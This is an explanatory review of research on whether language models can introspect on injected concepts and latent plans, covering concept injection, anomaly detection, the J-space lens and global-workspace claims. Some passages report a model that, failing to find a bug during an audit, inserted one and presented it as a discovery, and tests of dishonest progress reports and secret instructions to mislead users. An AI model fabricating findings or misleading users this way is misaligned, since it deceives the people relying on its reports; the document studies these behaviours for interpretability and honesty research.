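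That answer is correct but proves little, because bread has nothing to do with clocks and a stranger reading the conversation would probably say the same. Lindsey therefore reran the same conversation, but injected the direction for *bread* into the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model became more likely to claim it had meant to say *bread*.

The model's mistake makes this result informative. When the model correctly denies having intended *bread*, it may only be detecting that the word is out of place, but nothing in the text gives it a reason to wrongly accept the word as intended. Similarly, if a man's account of last Tuesday changes after someone secretly alters his diary, the new account is false, but it shows that he has been relying on the diary.

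The conversation reads the same with and without the injection, so the text can't explain the difference in the model's answers. Lindsey injected the concept only at the tokens of the sentence, so any effect on the later answer had to pass through the cache. Injecting *bread* while the model read the question about its intention didn't have a similar effect, so it isn't enough for *bread* to be active when the model answers. A general disturbance doesn't explain the change either, because Lindsey measured it against runs with an unrelated concept or no injection, whichever produced fewer denials.

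Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Denials dropped most in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, and less in many of the others. The smaller drops may be noise, because he took each model's best result across many layers and five injection strengths. The best of many noisy measurements can look like an effect even when there is none.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word as its own, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason was so strange that the model then took back its claim that it had intended the word. So a model's claim about what it intended can depend on its earlier state even when its explanation of that intention is made up.

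The experiment doesn't quite show that the model retrieved a stored intention. Lindsey injected *bread* at the tokens of the sentence, which the model would also use if it worked out its answer again from the beginning. The injection would then make *bread* seem a natural thing to say. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer from the raw text and looking up an earlier one. Injecting the concept only at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, would help distinguish them.

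In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied intentions that researchers had not implanted. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models given an open-ended prompt had largely settled on a topic before writing the first token. When the researchers prefilled an opening on a different topic, the model's next-token predictions became less certain. The researchers traced part of such effects to an internal measure of how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own earlier predictions. So a departure from a plan can register inside the model and affect how it continues, even if nobody asks about it.

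When asked, the models could also report that someone had prefilled their response. But they did so through a different mechanism, which became active only just before they gave their assessment. A model may therefore detect that the text has departed from its plan without basing its written answer on that signal.

In both experiments, the model compares a word on the page with what it was going to write, as Anscombe's shopper checks his basket against his list. To revise a plan, the model would have to question the plan itself, often before it has written anything that differs from the plan.

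### What an outsider could work out

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters whether a stranger could give the same answer. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever helped cause his answer, but anyone else could have given the same answer by reading the thermometer.

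The example is an objection to a definition from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps to cause the description. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, which means that introspection must give more reliable information about the model's states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

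One study tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

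The temperature example illustrates the requirement well, but it provides little evidence about plans. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the setting affects the model only through the tokens that get picked. A latent plan, by contrast, is in the activations, where later computation could in principle access it.

The outsider should be a different model, because a fresh copy of the same model would form the same plan from the same text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used a different model for comparison and concluded that models can have privileged access to facts about their own behaviour. But the models it tested struggled to predict what they would do in tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, though a model that does well on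 one task doesn't necessarily do well on another.

A model can predict its own behaviour without knowing a plan it has already formed. If asked how it would finish a couplet, for example, it can begin to finish it and report the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a simulation would count as privileged access, because other models can't run it as well as the model itself can.

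Experiments with injected concepts avoid this problem, because no simulation from the text alone would reveal the injected state.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also asked models directly about their current state. He told a model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. Then he asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

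Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

The model's "yes" is harder to explain than its naming of the concept. Steering a model towards *bread* makes it likely to write *bread* in any conversation, but *bread* has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and the model didn't answer yes more often. It seems to have detected that its state didn't fit the context.

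Opus 4.1 rarely noticed injected concepts without being told what to look for. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. A model reasoning about a poem is usually given even less prompting to examine its own state.

### An alarm without a description

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of its coherent responses at any layer. *Apple* made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses, and the rest also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

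Three further experiments suggest that the models detect an injection in one way and arrive at its name in another:

- The researchers prefilled the injected word earlier in the conversation, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to report one.
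- They stopped steering before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when they had steered its later layers.
- They measured how soon the guesses appeared. Wrong ones came about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer, as if continued steering had slowly pushed the model towards the right word.

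Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. Some of the detections may not be genuine. At one setting, the steered Qwen model also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of responses and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports.

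A model that detects a plan but can't identify its content is seriously limited in revising it. Suppose the planned word is *rabbit*, but the model detects only that something odd is influencing its next line and guesses *apple*. It may write that it will avoid apples, which does nothing about *rabbit*. It can't compare the planned word with an alternative or check whether the word breaks a user's ban on animals. It can still stop or start again, much as Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answers under steering, but a restart may produce the same plan because the prompt that led to it is still there.

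A mechanism that detects unusual states may not respond to an ordinary plan, even if the plan is wrong. For example, planning to end a line about a carrot with *rabbit* is normal, but it could be the wrong choice if the previous poem ended the same way.

Singh and colleagues conclude that models reporting an injection may be responding to irregularity in general rather than to their internal states in particular. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When given the choice of an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention, neither model could reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt.

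*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change by a route other than the model's own text and doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. For revision, this dispute matters less than the model's failure to identify what the state contains. A model that knew it was about to write *rabbit* could reconsider the word whether the idea came from an injection, the prompt or its own habits. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent what a state contains without representing where it came from.

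### Signals that never reach the answer

A model can also carry information about an injected thought while denying that it detected one. *Latent Introspection* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by injecting a thought, switching the steering off, and then asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone relying on the model's answers would have concluded that it had noticed nothing.

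The researchers then used the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% about 60 layers into the 64-layer model, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

They also added a document to the prompt, which explained how later computation can reach cached states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect on answers to this question.

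However, the model doesn't seem to have used the document as directions. With the document, accuracy was 84% when the prompt falsely claimed that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, and 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. (These figures average the accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The document may work by making the model more or less willing to claim such an ability.

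Some of the extra "yes" answers may also reflect uncertainty. Injections hardly affected answers to obvious questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

A signal that fades before the output is of little use in written reasoning. A "yes" that peaks near layer 60, like any result the model computes late in the stack, leaves later tokens few layers in which to use it unless the model first writes it out. But traces of the injection remain in the cache, so a later question can bring the signal back.

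A chain of thought might bring out the signal by itself if the model began by considering which ideas seemed prominent. When asked whether a concept seemed particularly salient, Qwen answered with 68% to 84% accuracy, even though the question didn't mention injection. But the experiment measured only the first word after "The answer is", and Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so neither study let the model reason before it answered.

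The researchers could also recover some information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and looked at which number its late layers favoured. At best, this gave 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits. The model identified *programming* almost every time, but never *cats* or *bread*. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. The model may more easily use concepts in the J-space, which it is ready to put into words.

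### Where the alarm comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Gemma3-27B detects injected thoughts. By default, the model answers "no" when asked about an injected thought, and certain features in its later layers, called gates, promote that answer. Just after the point of injection, a very large number of other features each respond weakly to changes in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

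When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate. Many different concepts suppress the same gates, so a suppressed gate gives the rest of the model evidence that something has happened but probably little information about what.

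The circuit depends on post-training. Before it, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after successive stages of post-training, none of which involved injected concepts. After supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, OLMo reported an injection 11.5 percentage points *less* often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one.

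Post-training also seems to suppress these reports. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to add to the model's activations throughout. On concepts they hadn't used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct reports of both the injection and its content by 55, with no false reports. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it already detects. A model that denies having a plan may therefore have more access to it than its answers show.

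All of these states were injected from outside, and a mechanism that notices injected states might not work on states the model computes itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that such a mechanism can work on both. In models trained to report simple internal signals, the components that report injected signals also help, to a moderate extent, to report signals that arise naturally. These signals are much simpler, though, than a plan to end a line with *rabbit*.

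Training can also help models report content more accurately. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned models to detect steering. According to Macar and colleagues, the best results on new concepts were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming the concept, without false reports. So the poor naming in other experiments isn't a fixed limit of these models, although the training may have created an ability they didn't have before.

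But noticing an influence doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* notes that, in Rivera and Africa's results, the ability to detect steering didn't guarantee the ability to resist it. A model trained this way could correctly report that something was pushing it towards *rabbit* and still end the line with *rabbit*.

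## Which internal states can deliberate reasoning reach?

A model may detect that something is pushing it to end a line with *rabbit* without being able to name the word or resist it. One possible reason is that only some of a model's internal states are in a form that the rest of the model can use. A plan in any other form could still determine how the line ends, but the model's reasoning might be unable to use it.

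In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for states with this wider availability, which resembles what Block calls access. They started with states representing concepts that a model was ready to put into words, then tested whether the model also used those states to plan, reason and follow instructions. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

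### The Jacobian lens

A small change to a model's state partway through its layers affects what it writes later. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: it lists how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. In a single context, a state may promote a word for reasons peculiar to that context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the table over a thousand passages of text, and over the effects of each token on itself and on all later tokens:

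Jˡ = E[∂hⱼᴸ / ∂hᵢˡ] for j ≥ i

Here hᵢˡ is the residual stream at token *i* and layer *l*, *L* is the final layer, and E stands for the average. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this averaged table and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(hᵢˡ) = softmax(W norm(Jˡhᵢˡ))

The function norm rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores. The output is a ranked list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Leaving out Jˡ gives the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers.

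Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. These directions outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any state. The J-space therefore includes only what a few directions can reproduce together, usually 25 or fewer, each with a positive weight. This part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The lists of words are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predict the next token. The J-space seems to operate in the layers between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

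### Changing what the model names

The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. *Soccer* ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered, and the answer was soccer. When they swapped the *Soccer* direction for the *Rugby* direction at every token, Claude named rugby instead.

This is partly true by construction, because the lens picks out directions that make a model write particular words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether other parts of a concept's representation would work as well. They recorded the model's activations as it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about rugby", subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into the part in the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of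 trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

In most trials, the model could also name a concept that the researchers had injected while it read the user's message. They had prefilled its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether it could identify the concept, but not whether it would have noticed the injection, which Lindsey's earlier experiments had tested.

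Written reasoning can use a plan only if later tokens can retrieve it. About 1% of the attention heads in these layers seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Switching them off reduced the rate at which the model named injected concepts from 54% of trials to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. A plan outside the J-space would still be in the cache, but these heads would be less likely to copy it to later tokens.

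### Planned rhymes, answers and actions

After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". *Fight* was already in the J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with *light*, the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In this couplet, the state in the J-space meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a latent plan. But the researchers made the replacement at every token, so the result doesn't show whether changing the state only at the line break would have been enough to change the line.

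Answers can appear in the J-space before the model starts its turn. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of something, such as an animal, without revealing it yet. The item it eventually named was usually at or near the top of the lens output while the model was still reading the request. Before post-training, the model tended to represent its choice only once its turn had begun.

Another prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as *repeat* when the model was going to choose A again, and *switch* when it was going to choose B. Swapping the directions for these words between the two versions of the prompt reversed the choice in both cases. The encoded decision therefore caused the choice, but the answer was a single letter, so the model wrote no text before it that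 the decision could have shaped.

In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found *panic* in the lens at the comma where the text turned towards this idea. *Fake* appeared at the verb *add*, before the model had written anything that suggested deception, and stayed while the model wavered between inserting the bug and making one more honest attempt to find one. This looks like deliberation about an action in progress. But the researchers only read the states in this case, so they can't tell whether *fake* influenced the outcome.

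### Using one state for many purposes

On Stich's account, a belief can combine with many others to produce new conclusions. Some concepts in the J-space work in a similar way. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping *spider* for *ant* in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 similar questions. This is better evidence of reasoning than the sport experiment, because the direction for *ant* promotes the word *ant*, whereas the model answered with a number. Swapping the animals also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the effect did not come from a trace of *6* in the direction for *ant*.

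The researchers also swapped *France* for *China* in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. They tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. At normal strength 76 succeeded, and at double strength 101 did. Country swaps almost always worked, while number swaps never did at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

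A planned word would pass the same test if swapping *rabbit* for *habit* also changed the model's answer to the question "Will the next line mention an animal?" The rhyme experiment measured only the line itself, so it doesn't show whether the model could use its plan in other reasoning.

### Information that bypasses the J-space

Claude can use the same piece of information through the J-space in one task and without it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in an unnamed language and exchanged that language for another in the J-space. With other passages, they changed any count of characters per line from the forties to the sixties. These are typical results:

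| Information | Task | In the J-space? | Result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name it | Yes | *Spanish* became *French* |
| Language | Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | Claude still wrote in Spanish |
| Language | Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Claude still detected it |
| Line width | State the number of characters | Yes | 46 became 65 |
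| Line width | Give the number's first letter | Yes | F became S |
| Line width | Continue with suitable line breaks | No | The breaks stayed in the same place |

When researchers replaced *Spanish* in the J-space, Claude kept writing in Spanish. So finding *rabbit* with the lens or a probe wouldn't show that it affected the line.

Claude uses line width to place line breaks without representing it in the J-space, but can represent it there when a question requires it. A plan that works the same way might become available to reasoning if someone asked about it. But changing the J-space copy of line width might not change the line breaks, because the mechanism that places them normally works without that copy.

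Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that researchers can now distinguish decisions Claude made deliberately from those that happened automatically. Making this distinction for a new task requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

Researchers also removed Claude's ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words it was about to write. Claude still wrote fluently, judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage. With the strongest version of this ablation, it could hardly answer questions that required an unstated intermediate step. It was also worse than the smaller, unablated Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. The worse sonnets are consistent with planned rhymes depending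 on the J-space, though sonnets can also get worse for other reasons.

Ablating the J-space hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. Written reasoning can therefore make up for some of what the ablation removes.

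### Holding a thought and keeping one out

A model that reconsiders a plan while writing about something else has to hold a concept that isn't in its current sentence. Claude can hold such a concept when asked. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and *orange* was the top word in the lens midway through *crookedly*. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, *nine* appeared in the lens at one depth and *seven* at later layers while Claude kept copying the sentence.

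Keeping a concept out of the J-space was harder. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant made it appear there much less often than telling the model to focus on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. Telling the model not to think about a concept had little effect compared with just mentioning it, and a mention put the concept in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it did. A chain of thought that rejects *rabbit* by name may therefore keep *rabbit* active. The rejection could still succeed, since a concept in the J-space doesn't have to reach the output.

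A model may need to represent a word to avoid saying it. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The researchers asked the model to name either the country described or one that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing *France* from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by naming France. Disrupting another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The model apparently used its representation of France to avoid naming it. This resembles detecting and rejecting a planned word, except that here the sentence implied the word and the user asked the model to avoid it.

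A plan may not stay in the J-space for long. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the colours displaced the animals within a few words. A long chain of thought could likewise push *rabbit* out of the J-space, and the model would then have to retrieve it from the cache.

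Difficult reasoning may also compete with the plan it is about. Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but when the model held a concept while doing arithmetic, the concept and the computed answer rarely appeared at the same token. The answer appeared somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of these trials, compared with 95% when the model did only the arithmetic.

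A model may successfully control its J-space without changing its other representations. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, *Python* became much more prominent in the lens. They also removed the J-space component from a probe for the code's actual language, and the output of that probe hardly changed. If part of a plan for *rabbit* lies outside the J-space, a model could adopt *habit* in its reasoning without changing that part.

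### Objections that don't change the answer

Post-training seems to add signs of self-monitoring to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its response with the option it had liked less. Immediately after the prefill, the word *BUT* was prominent in the lens. It was much weaker before post-training, and when they prefilled the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that clearly didn't suit some other person.

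The model didn't act on this apparent objection. It argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and never for the one it had preferred. By contrast, it argued for a factual error or another person's unsuitable choice only 3% of the time, and otherwise corrected the text or ended its turn. So a state can be in the J-space, where the model could presumably report it, while the model defends the opposite choice. The model may have had less reason to object to an unwelcome preference than to a factual error, since neither option was wrong.

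In another experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with *fail* appeared in the lens in 93% of trials and *damn* in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither appeared when they told the model to think about the concept. The model may have noticed that it was thinking about the concept, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the words may be a response to the instruction itself. It is hard to tell which, because the concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful trials for comparison.

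In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the right answer to a geometry problem, 24, but kept writing 48. At one point it wrote, "The answer will be stated as 48. No! As 24!" Its final answer was 48, even though its reasoning had identified both the mistake and the correct answer.

### Training a model on what it would say

If a model acts on the same concepts it would use to explain itself, changing its explanations should also change its actions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce suitable answers, they gave the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to give those answers without the principles. They did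 not train it on better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one, and the model had to write a progress report. In the other, the model played a professional with secret instructions to mislead users. Another language model scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated both tests after ablating J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training:

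| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, with ablation | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Ablation removed most of training's benefit on the fabricated bug and left the untrained model unchanged. It made both models more dishonest on the secret instructions, but the gap between them only narrowed from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of training's benefit there must have depended on something other than what was ablated.

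For the first result, the researchers trained only the model's answers to questions about what it should do, yet the concepts in those answers then helped determine what it did when nobody asked. This links report with control, because improving the reports would not have changed the behaviour if the two depended on separate states. Still, both tests measured how honestly the model wrote to a user. In the first, the agent had already inserted the bug, so the test doesn't show whether the training would have stopped it from inserting it. The comparison with the untrained model also can't separate the effect of reflecting on particular tasks from that of reading a lot of ethical writing.

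The revision here came from training, which changed the model's parameters before the test, rather than from the model's own reasoning. The model wrote no reflection during the test. It may have been inclined to be honest from the start, without having to form a dishonest plan and then detect and reject it.

### Is the J-space really a workspace?

Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use. Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the comparison with language models, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery of a global workspace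 in these models a landmark, but they also describe important differences from the brain.

In the brain, signals circulate repeatedly through the same networks, so a person can hold a thought and rework it before speaking. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly substitute for this circulation, and that a model also forms a loop when it writes tokens and reads them back. If so, a model that needs more than one pass to reconsider a plan has to write tokens to do so.

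The J-space can hold about 25 active words, though many of them are variations on one idea, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. A model can also attend directly to states from much earlier in the text, which would have faded for a person. But it has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, and Dehaene and Naccache think it probably lacks any sense of a continuing self.

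They also proposed a test of whether the J-space helps carry information across a gap. The Anthropic team tried a version in which the first word of a sequence determined the last (*violin* always led to *river*), with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps, but not those with no gap. A plan for the end of a line has to last across a similar gap.

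Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some of Claude's representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these representations form a single workspace. For example, concepts useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. In that case, success with sports and countries would be weak evidence that reasoning can reach a planned action.

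The lens is approximate. It has directions only for single tokens, so *blackmail* shows up as *black*. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words, and using it to swap *Tchaikovsky* for *Beethoven* changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. Some plans may have no short name, such as a plan to use a certain sound, which most of the open models in the rhyme experiments seemed to have. The lens also lists words without the relations between them, so *rabbit* could be on the list because the model plans to write it or because it is trying to avoid it. A plan to write *rabbit* may also be missing from the list because the model holds it in a form that the lens can't read.

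Nearly all the experiments used Claude, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Anthropic has published code so that others can do the same. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space. That matters for plans because most work on tool calls and encoded answers has used much smaller open models.
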